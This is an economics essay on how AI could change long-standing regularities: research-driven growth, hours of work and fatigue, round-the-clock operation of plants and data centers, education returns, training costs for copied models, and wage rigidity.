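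Splitting compute between production and research works better than using it all for either one. If compute grows 20 percent a year, output grows 20 percent a year when all of it goes to production and 5.9 percent when all of it goes to research. Restrepo also derives the best split, which in this example puts about 21 percent of compute into research if people value each percentage gain in consumption equally and discount the future by 2 percent a year. An economy that starts with too little research should devote a larger share to it at first.

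Ideas still get harder to find in Restrepo's economy, and a higher β still means slower growth. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and point out that better fishermen don't put more fish in the pond. But β may partly reflect human limits, because people can combine only so many ideas at once and need longer training as knowledge accumulates.

The average ability of researchers may also fall as a larger share of the population enters research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that adjusts for this effect and implies a β of about 1.7. Copies of the best AI researcher would all be equally able, so this lower figure may be a better guide to automated research.

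### When output buys more compute

Growth in Restrepo's model is fast but steady. It doesn't explode because he takes the growth of compute as given. If compute grows 20 percent a year, it keeps growing at that rate however rich the economy becomes and however good its technology gets.

In a real economy, companies buy computers with part of their output. Suppose $1 million worth of computers produces $500,000 of output a year, and companies spend 40 percent of that on more computers. If none wear out, the stock of computers grows by 20 percent a year. If technology doubles what each computer produces, spending the same 40 percent raises that growth to 40 percent a year. The additional computers also do more research, which improves technology again.

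If β is 3.4 and technology initially grows 5.9 percent a year, the growth rate of compute doubles in about ten years. The equations give infinite output after about 21 years, so some other input would have to become scarce before then.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, growth keeps accelerating but output is finite at every date. This happens if machines do all production while technology improves at a steady rate. In the second, output becomes infinite by a particular date, as in the example.

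Growth can also explode before machines do everything. Suppose compute does all research, the number of workers is constant, and capital of all kinds receives a share α of income from production. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is 1, output is proportional to A × K^α. If companies invest a constant fraction of output, capital ends up growing 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Research effort grows at the same rate as capital, so

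growth of A ∝ A^(1/(1 − α) − β).

Growth accelerates if 1/(1 − α) is larger than β, that is, if each improvement in technology funds more than enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

| Production | Capital's share of income | Growth explodes if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Automated about as much as today | 33% | 1.5 |
| Mostly automated | 71% | 3.4 |
| Fully automated, with land receiving 5% | 95% | 20 |
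| Fully automated, with no scarce land | 100% | Any value |

Automating research alone would therefore not make growth explode if β is 3.4, but it might if research concentrated on chips and software. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that β is below 1 for both chips and AI software, although both fields may have benefited from discoveries elsewhere.

If production can't grow without people, the number of people still matters even when machines do all the research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where capital and labor are complements in production and β is about 3. In that economy, automating research raises long-run growth in income per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth stops depending on population growth only if machines can also do enough of the production, or if β is much lower than it has been for the economy as a whole.

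Scarce land could also stop explosive growth. In the Cobb-Douglas case, land's share of income is always 5 percent. If σ is below 1, that share rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and growth eventually slows. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before it slows, because natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income.

Research may have a maximum speed. If each experiment depends on the result of the last one, a million researchers may finish not much sooner than a thousand. AI researchers may also need information that only everyday economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs after years in a factory. Low expected profits could also limit research. A company that expects a rival to replace its invention within a week has little reason to pay for developing it, although governments could still fund the research.

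These limits are hard to measure with past data because there have never been enough human researchers to put the limits to the test. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include the feedback from output to research, yet growth still accelerates only slowly when automation continues at its postwar pace.

### Machine-made mathematics

The clearest evidence that machines can supply research effort comes from mathematics. In one small example, Aghion and colleagues published a proof that growth can explode without full automation, but its last step was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and gave a correct proof. In notes on his copy of the paper, Jones links to another proof, by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and calls it elegant. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, including some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

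These results make it harder to argue that research requires a human mind. They are weaker evidence about economic growth, because mathematics needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. A new battery, by contrast, has to survive years of charging, and somebody has to build a factory to make it. Restrepo's growth formula holds only if machines do every bottleneck task in research, including the physical ones.

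A run of discoveries also can't show whether faster growth will last. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world has about as many human researchers, and the chips' total capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

Suppose AI raised research effort a hundredfold and effort then stayed there. If β is 3.4 and productivity had been growing 1 percent a year, productivity would rise by about 55 percent in the first year. After ten years it would be growing by about 3 percent a year, and after thirty years by about 1 percent again. Growth would stay high only if the economy kept adding compute.

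## Which regularities come from the need for rest and a limited pace of work?

An economy's supply of human labor depends on how long people work as well as how many there are. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that hours worked per person fell by an average of 0.46 percent a year in 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, or about 45 percent in total. The earliest figures for most of these countries are extrapolations.

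In the United States, hours per worker kept falling after the Second World War, as they had since 1830. The country can look like an exception because hours per working-age adult showed no clear trend between 1950 and 2013, but that was only because a growing share of adults had jobs. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week. If weekly hours fall by 0.46 percent a year, going from 40 to 15 takes about 210 years.

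### Buying leisure

A higher wage has two opposite effects on hours. An hour off now costs more in lost pay, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But people are also richer, and they can afford more time off (the income effect). Boppart and Krusell show that hours fall steadily if the income effect is slightly stronger. In their model, when productivity and wages rise by a factor x,

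hours change by a factor x^(−ν), and consumption by a factor x^(1−ν),

where ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν is 0.2, roughly what the long-run data imply, doubling productivity cuts hours by 13 percent and raises consumption by 74 percent. People take most of the gain as goods and the rest as time.

Adults also work fewer hours on average in richer countries. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) uses household surveys from 48 countries. Adults average 28.5 hours a week in low-income countries and 18.9 in high-income ones, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. When one country has twice the output per hour of another, its adults typically work about 10 percent fewer hours. A model in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos) suggests that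 the income effect explains more of this gap than the higher taxes in rich countries do.

The historical and cross-country evidence differ in some respects. Boppart and Krusell attribute nearly all of the historical decline in hours worked to shorter hours per worker, while Bick and colleagues attribute three quarters of the gap between poor and rich countries to differences in how many adults work. In most countries, better-paid workers work fewer hours than lower-paid workers, but in the richest countries they work as much or more.

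This pattern comes from what people want to do with their income, so it could continue even if software did most of the work. Hours might even fall faster for people who own shares in AI companies, because dividends make them richer without raising the wage they give up by taking an hour off. Dividends therefore have an income effect but no substitution effect. If someone's only income is a wage and that wage halves, however, the same model with ν at 0.2 predicts that they will work 15 percent longer.

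### Tired workers

Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014) reanalyzes records from British munitions factories during the First World War, when the government had suspended limits on working time. The main data are 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups of workers, including one of 100 women who shaped fuse parts on lathes. Average weekly hours in these groups ranged from 24 to 72.5. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept careful counts of output.

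Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, a 10 percent longer week raised output by only about 1.7 percent, an effect that is hard to distinguish from zero. Pencavel's estimates imply that lengthening the week from 49 to 63 hours, a 29 percent increase, raised output by about 14 percent. Output peaked at around 63 hours, and a 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one.

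Losing the Sunday rest day also lowered output by about 10 percent for the same weekly hours. Seven ten-hour days therefore produced slightly less than six eight-hour days. *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2016) later examined whether a long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next one starts.

The threshold probably varies between jobs. Pencavel found no clear slowdown among 43 women who cut shell casings, though most of them worked fewer than 49 hours. A 2017 study of call-center agents by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found that 1 percent more hours went with 0.9 percent more calls, however long the day was, according to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* Neither study assigned hours at random. The munitions data may also understate fatigue, because people who became ill from overwork dropped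 out of the figures.

Fatigue could also explain the historical fall in hours. Before 1920, American factory weeks were longer than 48 hours. As wages rose, the last tired hours of the week became too expensive for what they produced, so employers had a reason to shorten the week even if nobody asked for more leisure. Pencavel shows that American data from the decades after 1890 fit both explanations about equally well. In each case, a 1 percent rise in wages goes with a fall in hours of about 0.27 percent. But if output is proportional to hours below 48, fatigue can't explain why hours kept falling after the 48-hour week became standard. The income effect explains that period better.

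Software doesn't get tired, so its owner doesn't need to limit its hours. A language model can become less reliable as the record of a long task grows, but an operator can restart it from a summary in seconds. But the people who check its work still need rest, and they miss more mistakes when they're tired.

### Factories at night

Because people prefer to sleep at night, many machines sit idle for much of the week. Shapiro (1996), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, compared two measures of how long American factories run. Plants surveyed by the Census Bureau averaged 97 of the week's 168 hours from 1974 to 1992. An estimate based on how many people worked late shifts gave only 54.5 hours for 1951 to 1990, partly because it leaves out weekends and because some plants run at night with very few people. Production workers averaged 40.4 hours, almost the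 same as the 40.5 hours that TrendForce's *United States* (2026) gives for all of manufacturing in October 2026.

Shapiro estimates that night work costs employers at least 25 percent more per hour. Suppose a crew costs $1,000 an hour during a 40-hour daytime week and $1,250 an hour at any other time. The owner also pays a fixed weekly amount for the plant, however long it runs. The table shows the total cost per hour of operation for three plants. In the last column, software replaces the crew and costs $1,000 an hour at all times.

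| Plant and its weekly cost | 40 hours, human crew | 168 hours, human crews | 168 hours, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing workshop, $4,000 | $1,100 | $1,214 | $1,024 |
| Machine shop, $20,000 | $1,500 | $1,310 | $1,119 |
| Refinery, $200,000 | $6,000 | $2,381 | $2,190 |

An owner who wants more output can add a night shift or build a second plant to run by day. The night shift adds $250 an hour in extra wages, while a second sewing workshop adds $100 an hour in plant costs, so the workshop closes in the evening. A second refinery would add $5,000 an hour, so the refinery runs all night. This reasoning fits Shapiro's data, in which clothing factories ran 44.6 hours a week and petroleum plants ran 156.8.

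Software lowers costs most for the machine shop, by 15 percent compared with the cheapest human schedule. The refinery saves only 8 percent because it already runs around the clock. Real machinery plants averaged 69 hours a week, although in the example they should never close. This may be because a 25 percent pay premium doesn't attract enough people to staff every night and weekend, or because a plant that runs four times as long has to sell four times as much.

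The premium rose by about three percentage points after 2000, according to *The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2026). The share of American employees at work at 11 p.m. fell by more than a quarter between 1973 and 2023. Biddle and Hamermesh attribute much of this decline to rising incomes, since richer people give up some pay to avoid bad hours as well as long ones. Retail was an exception for most of the period because shops stayed open longer. France had a similar decline, but Britain did not. People with less education are more likely to work at night, so they would lose the most if software made the premium unnecessary.

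Ending idle time would raise output substantially, but only once. If every American factory went from its average hours to 168 hours a week with the same total amount of labor, factory output in a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital receives a third of income would rise by 20 percent from a starting average of 97 hours, or by 46 percent from 54.5. These gains equal about 9 and 19 years of productivity growth at 2 percent a year. After that, output could grow no faster than before, because hours could not rise further. The gain would be smaller in practice, since machines that run longer wear out sooner and need time for repairs.

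### Data centers at night

Computers need repairs too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Training still ran more than 90 percent of the time.

Uneven demand is harder to fix. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek now charges twice as much at busy times. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), the higher price applies during the three hours before noon and the four hours after 2 p.m. in Beijing, so the price drops over lunch. It applies only from Monday to Friday (paddo, *The Token Price Became a Timetable*, 2026), and the other 133 hours of the week are half price. A human night shift costs at least a quarter more than a day shift because workers are scarce at night, whereas DeepSeek charges half as much at night because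 it has fewer customers then.

The discount doesn't mean that chips are plentiful at night. A million tokens of output from DeepSeek's larger model now cost $1.98 even off-peak, well above the earlier flat price of $0.87, and $3.96 at peak times (Rai 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Token prices also moved in the opposite direction from chip rents in 2026 (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so they are an imperfect guide to how busy chips are.

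DeepSeek published more direct evidence in early 2025. Over one day, the number of chips answering customers averaged 82 percent of its peak. At quiet times, the company moved spare chips to research and training, which can happen at any hour. Customers in other time zones can also use chips that would otherwise be idle. The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* pointed out that DeepSeek's night discount at the time covered part of the day in Europe and the United States. The current schedule is less convenient for Europeans. Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est à Pékin* (2026) notes that it splits the French working day in two. In summer, French users pay double from 8 a.m. until noon.

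Electricity also costs more at certain hours. 凤凰网's *Deepseek调价居然和电有关？* (2026) describes new industrial power prices in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. In summer and winter, the highest rate applies from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., when solar power has faded, and is about ten times the lowest. A data center on those rates would pay the most for electricity just after office workers had gone home. The article also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning that chips could sit in a warehouse because there isn't enough power to run them.

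Much of the peak in demand comes from people at their desks giving AI systems work. If AI agents do more work without anyone waiting for the result, demand should spread more evenly over the day, and the night discount should shrink.

### Finishing a job sooner

Since people work at a limited pace, an employer who needs a job done quickly usually has to add people. Each new person brings costs that don't depend on hours worked, such as recruiting, training and supervision, and also has to talk to the others. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

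For example, suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of work. Each person works 40 hours a week and, from the first week, spends one hour a week with each teammate. They spend the first 20 of their remaining hours learning about the job.

| People | Weeks to finish | Hours paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1,222 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1,548 |
| 17 | 3.3 | 2,233 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 5,818 |

No team can finish in less than 3.3 weeks, and the fastest team costs more than twice as much as a single person. Real organizations reduce this cost by dividing people into small groups, but the groups still have to coordinate.

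Software can work faster without a larger team. A company can speed up a language model by having each set of chips serve fewer customers at once, though each answer then costs more. An AI system that worked at a person's pace, day and night, would finish the 1,000-hour job in six weeks. At five times that pace, it would take a little over eight days. Rush jobs would still cost more, but the extra money would pay for chips rather than time spent in meetings. Even if the faster pace doubled the price, the cost would rise by a smaller proportion than it would from hiring 17 people instead of one.

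The speed helps less if people have to approve each stage of the work. Suppose the fast system does the job in ten stages of 20 hours each, and a manager who works from nine to five on weekdays must approve each stage before the next begins. A stage that starts at nine in the morning finishes at five the next morning, then waits four hours for the manager. A stage that starts on Friday finishes on Saturday and waits until Monday. The job takes two weeks instead of eight days, and the system is idle 40 percent of the time.

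## Which regularities come from a limited life and slow learning?

People have to spend years learning skilled work, and their skill disappears when they retire or die. Books preserve the facts, but every new surgeon still has to practice. Suppose a country employs a million nurses, who train for four years and then work for forty. It has to train 25,000 new nurses a year to keep the number constant, so 100,000 people are always studying nursing instead of doing it.

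### Why people study when they are young

Economists call a person's stock of skill human capital. The standard account of when people build it comes from Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*. In his model, people produce skill mainly by giving up time in which they could have earned money. A unit of skill gained at age t is worth

P = [a ÷ (r + δ)] × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

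where a is what the skill earns per year, r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which skill fades, and T is the age of retirement.

Suppose r + δ is 5 percent and people retire at 65. A skill that earns $1,000 a year is then worth about $17,900 to a 20-year-old, $14,300 to a 40-year-old and $7,900 to a 55-year-old. It is worth less than $1,000 at 64 and nothing at 65.

In Ben-Porath's model, children start with so little skill that even full-time study adds less than they would like, so they go to school and earn nothing. Adults both work and learn, and they spend less time learning as its value falls. Pay therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and may fall near the end of working life as skills fade. Pay also peaks later than skill does, because workers shift time from learning to earning as they age.

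An immortal person who never retired would value the same skill at $20,000 at every age, only slightly more than an ordinary 20-year-old would. So if they learned at a human pace, they would still start with years of school, but they would never have a reason to stop learning. In this model, people begin with full-time study because they learn slowly, and they later stop learning because their lives are limited.

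### What a year of school is worth

Jacob Mincer turned these ideas into an equation that economists have since fitted to data from all over the world:

ln(earnings) = constant + βS + γ₁X + γ₂X²

S is years of schooling and X is years of work experience. The coefficient β is roughly the proportional increase in pay from one more year of school. If γ₁ is positive and γ₂ is negative, pay rises with experience, levels off and eventually falls.

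Estimates of β are usually between 8 and 10 percent, according to IZA World of Labor, although they range from 0.2 percent to more than 35 percent across countries. The equation doesn't show that school causes the higher pay, because people who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway. Economists address this by studying events unrelated to people's ability that changed how long they stayed in school, such as a rise in the school-leaving age.

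*Causal returns to education*, by Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, combines 191 causal estimates from 54 countries and finds an average return of about 10 percent per year of school. About 80 percent of the estimates were higher than those from simple comparisons of people with more and less schooling. One likely reason is that the policies these estimates are based on mostly affect people with little education, who gain more than most from an extra year. The 10 percent figure may therefore overstate what a university graduate would gain from another degree.

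The return on that extra year also depends on how many working years remain after it. Suppose a year of study costs a year's pay and raises pay by 10 percent from then on. Someone with 45 years left to work earns a return of 9.9 percent a year. With 20 years left, the return is 7.8 percent, and with ten it is zero, because ten years of the extra 10 percent only repay the original cost.

Pay by age has roughly the shape Ben-Porath predicted. The Korea Daily's *Median Annual Income in U.S. Jumps $20,000 in a Decade* gives official figures for full-time American workers in the second quarter of 2025. Median pay was $33,280 a year for those aged 16 to 19, $70,252 at 35 to 44, $70,824 at 45 to 54 and $67,392 at 55 to 64.

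The fall at the end may not happen in anyone's career, because these figures compare different people in the same year. If everyone's pay also rises by 1 percent a year, a typical worker who moves from the 45–54 group to the 55–64 group over ten years earns about 5 percent more at the end, rather than 5 percent less.

### Longer lives but fewer working hours

Hazan (2007) pointed out in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* that schooling in Ben-Porath's model depends on how many hours people expect to work, not how many years they live. Many economists used longer lives to explain why education spread as countries grew rich, reasoning that people study more when they have more years left to work.

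In Hazan's version, people study until another hour of it would add just enough to their later pay to make up for the hour of work they give up. If that hour of study raises pay by a fraction g, and H hours of work remain, this happens when

g × H = 1.

Each additional hour of study adds less than the one before, so g falls as people study more. They will therefore study longer only if H rises.

H fell for American men. At age 20, those born in 1840 could expect to work more than 117,000 hours over their lives, compared with fewer than 90,000 for those born in 1920. The later generation lived longer but retired earlier and worked about 40 hours a week instead of 60. Over roughly the same generations, the share of young Americans who finished high school rose from 2 percent to nearly 45 percent. *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply* (2009), Hazan's published version, found the same problem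 for the whole American population born between 1890 and 1970.

Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, replied that Hazan's condition doesn't hold once a model includes the chance of dying at each age. In the nineteenth century many people died in their thirties and forties, so a student could not count on using an education for long. As more people survived to retirement, schooling became a better investment even though lifetime hours fell. Shorter hours also meant that a student gave up less pay for each year of school.

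This dispute is about why schooling increased. Better machines could also have caused the increase by making education more valuable, as in the model that Grossman and his coauthors use to explain the stable labor share. Hazan's evidence doesn't challenge the prediction that people learn mostly when they are young.

### The burden of knowledge

Inventors have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying longer, or by mastering a narrower field and relying on teammates for the rest.

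In a 2009 study of American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, Jones found that the age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average team grew by about 17 percent per decade, and a measure of specialization based on how rarely inventors switched fields rose by about 6 percent. A later start shortens inventors' careers because they don't work to a later age to compensate. An inventor who begins at 30 instead of 25 and stops at 65 loses an eighth of a career.

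Later data support the trend towards specialization better than the trend towards longer training. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* shows that the median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate in the United States rose from 7.3 years in 1974 to 8.7 years by 1989, but was back at 7.3 in 2024.

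Scientists may now do more of their training after the doctorate. Clancy reports in *Age and the Impact of Innovations* that young scientists led 18 percent of the main research grants from the US National Institutes of Health in 1983 and about 3 percent in 2010, and that the age at first grant kept rising until at least 2020. Longer training could explain these trends, but so could competition from older scientists who stayed in their jobs.

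In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) studied specialization using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They measured how quickly each scientist entered new fields as their number of papers grew. When the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubled his number of papers, the number of fields he had worked in typically grew by about 65 percent. For the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, the figure was about 17 percent. Between 1900 and 2020, the share of new scientists who were generalists like Simon fell in all ten disciplines studied.

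Generalists published fewer papers, but more of their papers were disruptive, meaning that later work cited those papers without citing the research they built on. Disruptive work became rarer with age in every group, but late-career generalists produced it about as often as early-career specialists.

This seems to conflict with a 2025 study that Benjamin Jones cites in *AI in Research & Development* (2026) as evidence for the burden of knowledge. The study found that the further scientists move from their previous work, the less impact the new work tends to have, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. Both findings could be true if changing fields hurts most people but those who do it repeatedly are unusually good at it. Impact and disruption are also different measures.

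Another objection is that knowledge goes out of date, so newcomers don't have to learn all of it. In *Age, Death and the Nucleus of Invention* (2024), Esposito compared inventors whose collaborators had died before the age of 60. Those who lost a collaborator younger than 45 later produced 8 percent fewer patents than those who lost an older one, which suggests that younger colleagues pass on more useful knowledge. Esposito told UCLA Anderson Review that economic models might therefore overstate how much new inventors have to learn. Some of the difference may instead reflect lost projects, because a younger collaborator would have had more years of joint work ahead.

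Machines need not specialize as people do. Benjamin Jones points out that developers train AI models on nearly all available text, so one system can combine ideas from fields that no person could master together. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* that AI saves people effort when it digests the literature for them, but may filter out details that would later have proved valuable. In their model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant but can slow it in between.

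### Saving for retirement

People expect to outlive their working years, so they save. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg based a theory of saving on this in the 1950s. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year from 25 to 65, lives to 85 and wants to spend the same amount every year. If we ignore interest and public pensions, they spend $40,000 a year and save the other $20,000 while they work. They retire with $800,000 and spend it over the next 20 years.

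An economy with equal numbers of such people at every age would hold wealth worth ten years of its income, even though nobody left anything to their children. Real economies hold less, partly because public pensions replace private saving. Many retirees spend their savings more slowly than the theory predicts, since they want to leave money to their families or fear the cost of care. Even so, saving for retirement may account for much of the capital that people work with.

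AI systems don't save for old age, but people would still grow old if AI did most of the work. The theory predicts that they would save more if they expected their wages to end early. Suppose the worker in the example is 45, has saved $400,000 and learns that the job will disappear in ten years instead of twenty. To keep spending steady until 85, the worker has to cut spending from $40,000 to $25,000 a year and save $35,000 a year. Saving could therefore rise well before AI had replaced many people.

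### Training once for a million workers

Developers can copy a trained AI model, so its training is a fixed cost spread across all the copies, as in Hanson's formula for the wage of a copied mind.

Suppose a degree costs $200,000 in tuition and lost pay, and a graduate works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Suppose also that a model costs $1 billion to train, and its copies work around the clock for one year before a better model replaces them. The table leaves out interest and the cost of running the hardware.

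| Number of workers | Training cost per graduate | Training cost per copy | Per hour of work, graduate | Per hour of work, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2.50 | $114 |
| 1 million | $200,000 | $1,000 | $2.50 | $0.11 |
| 100 million | $200,000 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.001 |

Training a million graduates costs $200 billion, and that money must be spent again to replace them when they retire. The model is cheaper than the graduates per hour of work if it has more than about 46,000 copies, even though each copy works for only a year.

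These economies of scale favor large developers. A company that sells ten times as many copies as its rival can spend ten times as much on training without raising the cost per copy. Small improvements also become worth making. Nobody would take a course that raised their output by $10 a year, but the same improvement in a model with a million copies is worth $10 million a year. But if a trade, such as church organ repair, has only a few hundred practitioners, a developer might not recover the cost of training a model for it. The trade would be exposed mainly to general models that learned it along with everything else.

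In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines workers who are human minds running on computers and can be copied. Employers would want trainees who varied widely, because they could train many and copy only the best. Most workers would be near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson puts at 50 or more years of experienced life. The rise in pay with age would largely disappear, since few employers would need a beginner. Hanson still expects that after a few centuries of experience these minds would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

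Today's language models don't become inflexible in this way, because using a model doesn't normally change it. For the same reason, a copy that has answered customers' questions for a year is no better at it than one started this morning. But the developer can use records of that work to train a new version, which can learn from the experience of every copy, whereas a person learns mostly from their own.

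### When a better model arrives

Models become obsolete, though they don't wear out. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, and an old model running on it completes ten tasks an hour while a new one completes fifteen equally well. Switching to the new model cuts the cost per task from 20 cents to about 13, so the operator has a reason to replace every copy at once. The money already spent training the old model doesn't affect this choice.

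Human workers rarely become obsolete so suddenly. A hospital doesn't dismiss a 60-year-old surgeon when a better-trained 30-year-old graduates, because the younger surgeon can perform only one operation at a time and other patients still need surgery. If the hospital could copy the younger surgeon, it would have little reason to keep the older one.

Some old models stay in use, perhaps because they are cheaper to run for simple work or because a company has tested its software with one model and does not want to repeat the tests. But a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper so quickly that these reasons are unlikely to keep a model in wide use for as long as a human career.

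Ben-Porath's reasoning still applies to the developer, with the model's commercial life in place of a person's working life. A developer that earns $100 million a month above its running costs needs ten months to recover $1 billion in training costs. If it expects a rival to release a better model after six months, it has to find more customers or spend less on training. Developers often train major new models largely from scratch, so each generation of models still has to learn again, but they pay for this once per model instead of once per worker.

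### People's own returns to education

AI changes how much a person's skill earns and for how long, but cheap training for AI doesn't make it cheaper to send a person to university. If AI learns to do the same work at low cost, the skill loses its value, just as it would if the person retired. In the earlier example, a year of study that raises pay by 10 percent returns 9.9 percent a year over a 45-year career. If AI makes the skill worthless after ten years, the return is zero, even for a 20-year-old.

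AI could also make learning faster. If a good AI tutor cut the time needed to learn the same skill from a year to six months, the return over those ten years would rise from zero to about 15 percent. People would then have reason to study for shorter periods throughout their careers instead of for many years at the start.

A general fall in wages would affect how much people learn less than a fall in the value of particular skills. Ben-Porath showed that if learning takes only time and no money, the level of wages has no effect on how much people should learn, because lower wages reduce both the pay they give up while learning and the pay they gain from it. Tuition changes this because fees don't automatically fall when graduates' pay does. In Restrepo's model of full automation, education would raise pay only if it moved people into work that took more compute to replace.

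Some skills may keep their value longer than others. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, distinguishes between knowledge that people can learn from text and skills that come from personal experience, such as noticing that a student has stopped following a lesson. In his model, AI becomes able to use the knowledge cheaply but can never supply the experience-based skills. The return to ordinary cognitive skill falls as AI takes over routine office work, then recovers because the jobs that people keep also require it. The return to experience-based skill rises, and people invest more in it.

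Wong gives the example of IKEA, which introduced a chatbot in 2021 that soon handled about 47 percent of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior design consultants. This shows that retraining can be worthwhile even when AI takes over much of a job, but not that AI will never learn to design rooms with customers. Wong's argument for a permanent limit depends on the claim that no training data can capture what people learn from experience, which seems too strong. A system trained on recordings of thousands of lessons and on which students later passed could learn to recognize confusion without having been a student.

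The pay gap between American college graduates and high school graduates has changed little so far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, full-time workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of $1,752 a week in the third quarter of 2026, 76 percent more than the $993 median for high school graduates. The gap was 79 percent in the bureau's figures for 2024 and 78 percent in its figures for 2025.

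This small decline is weak evidence about AI. Pay rose fastest over those two years for people who had not finished high school, which suggests that something was raising wages at the bottom of the labor market. Most of the graduates in these figures finished their studies long before generative AI existed. Someone choosing a degree today needs to know how much they will earn with it in the 2040s, and the current pay gap is little help in predicting that.

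## Which regularities come from workers' morale and private interests?

Employers rarely reduce the dollar amount they already pay someone, a pattern economists call downward nominal wage rigidity ("nominal" means before adjusting for inflation). This holds even in recessions, when many unemployed people would do the same job for less. The pay for a skill can still fall behind inflation or other people's pay.

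### How often employers cut pay

Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2019), in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, used records from ADP, which processed the pay of about one in eight American workers between 2008 and 2016. In a typical year, 2.4 percent of people who stayed in the same job had their base pay cut, about a third had no change, and the rest got a raise. Even in the Great Recession, only 6.6 percent of salaried workers had a cut.

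Other studies find many more cuts. Jardim, Solon and Vigdor (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, examined payroll records from Washington State and found that in every twelve-month period studied, at least 20 percent of people who kept their jobs had a pay cut. A review with the same main title, by Elsby and Solon (2019), reports that the share is typically 15 to 25 percent when inflation is low.

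Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as pay. The Washington study divides earnings by hours, so a worker whose wage stays at $25 an hour can appear to have had a pay cut just by working less overtime. When Grigsby and colleagues include bonuses, their figure for pay cuts rises from 2.4 to 16 percent. But bonuses barely changed with the business cycle, so employers don't seem to use them to save jobs in a recession.

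### Why managers avoid pay cuts

The economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 330 managers, union leaders, recruiters and others in the northeastern United States in 1992 and 1993. According to his book *Work Motivation* (1999), resistance to pay cuts came mainly from managers, who expected the damage to morale to outweigh the savings. Workers would blame the company for having to live on less, and they would take the cut as an insult because they had come to see raises as recognition of good work.

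Morale matters to employers because close supervision costs too much, so they depend on workers to do the right thing when nobody is watching. Resentful workers do this less. New hires might accept lower pay, but they would resent it once they learned what their colleagues earned. Where workers seldom meet, as in fast-food restaurants with many part-time staff, employers can usually lower pay for new hires.

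In one of his first interviews, Bewley asked why the company laid people off instead of cutting everyone's pay. He recalled the answer in *The Work Goes On* (2026), a podcast from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section: "To get the misery out the door." Unlike workers who have been laid off, those whose pay has been cut still come to work the next morning.

Bewley now regrets calling his book *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession*, because some companies do cut pay. Workers usually accept a cut that clearly saves jobs, for example at a builder that can win more contracts by bidding lower. His sample wasn't random, but an experiment supports his claim that pay cuts damage morale. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe found in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* that a pay cut lowered workers' average output by more than 20 percent, while an equal raise did not increase it.

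### From rigid wages to unemployment

Suppose a furniture workshop employs ten people at $20 an hour. The first adds $38 an hour to its revenue, the second $36, and so on down to the tenth, who adds $20. Demand then falls, and the price of furniture drops by 10 percent, so the ninth worker now adds $19.80 and the tenth $18. The workshop lays off both if the wage stays at $20, but could keep all ten if it fell to $18.

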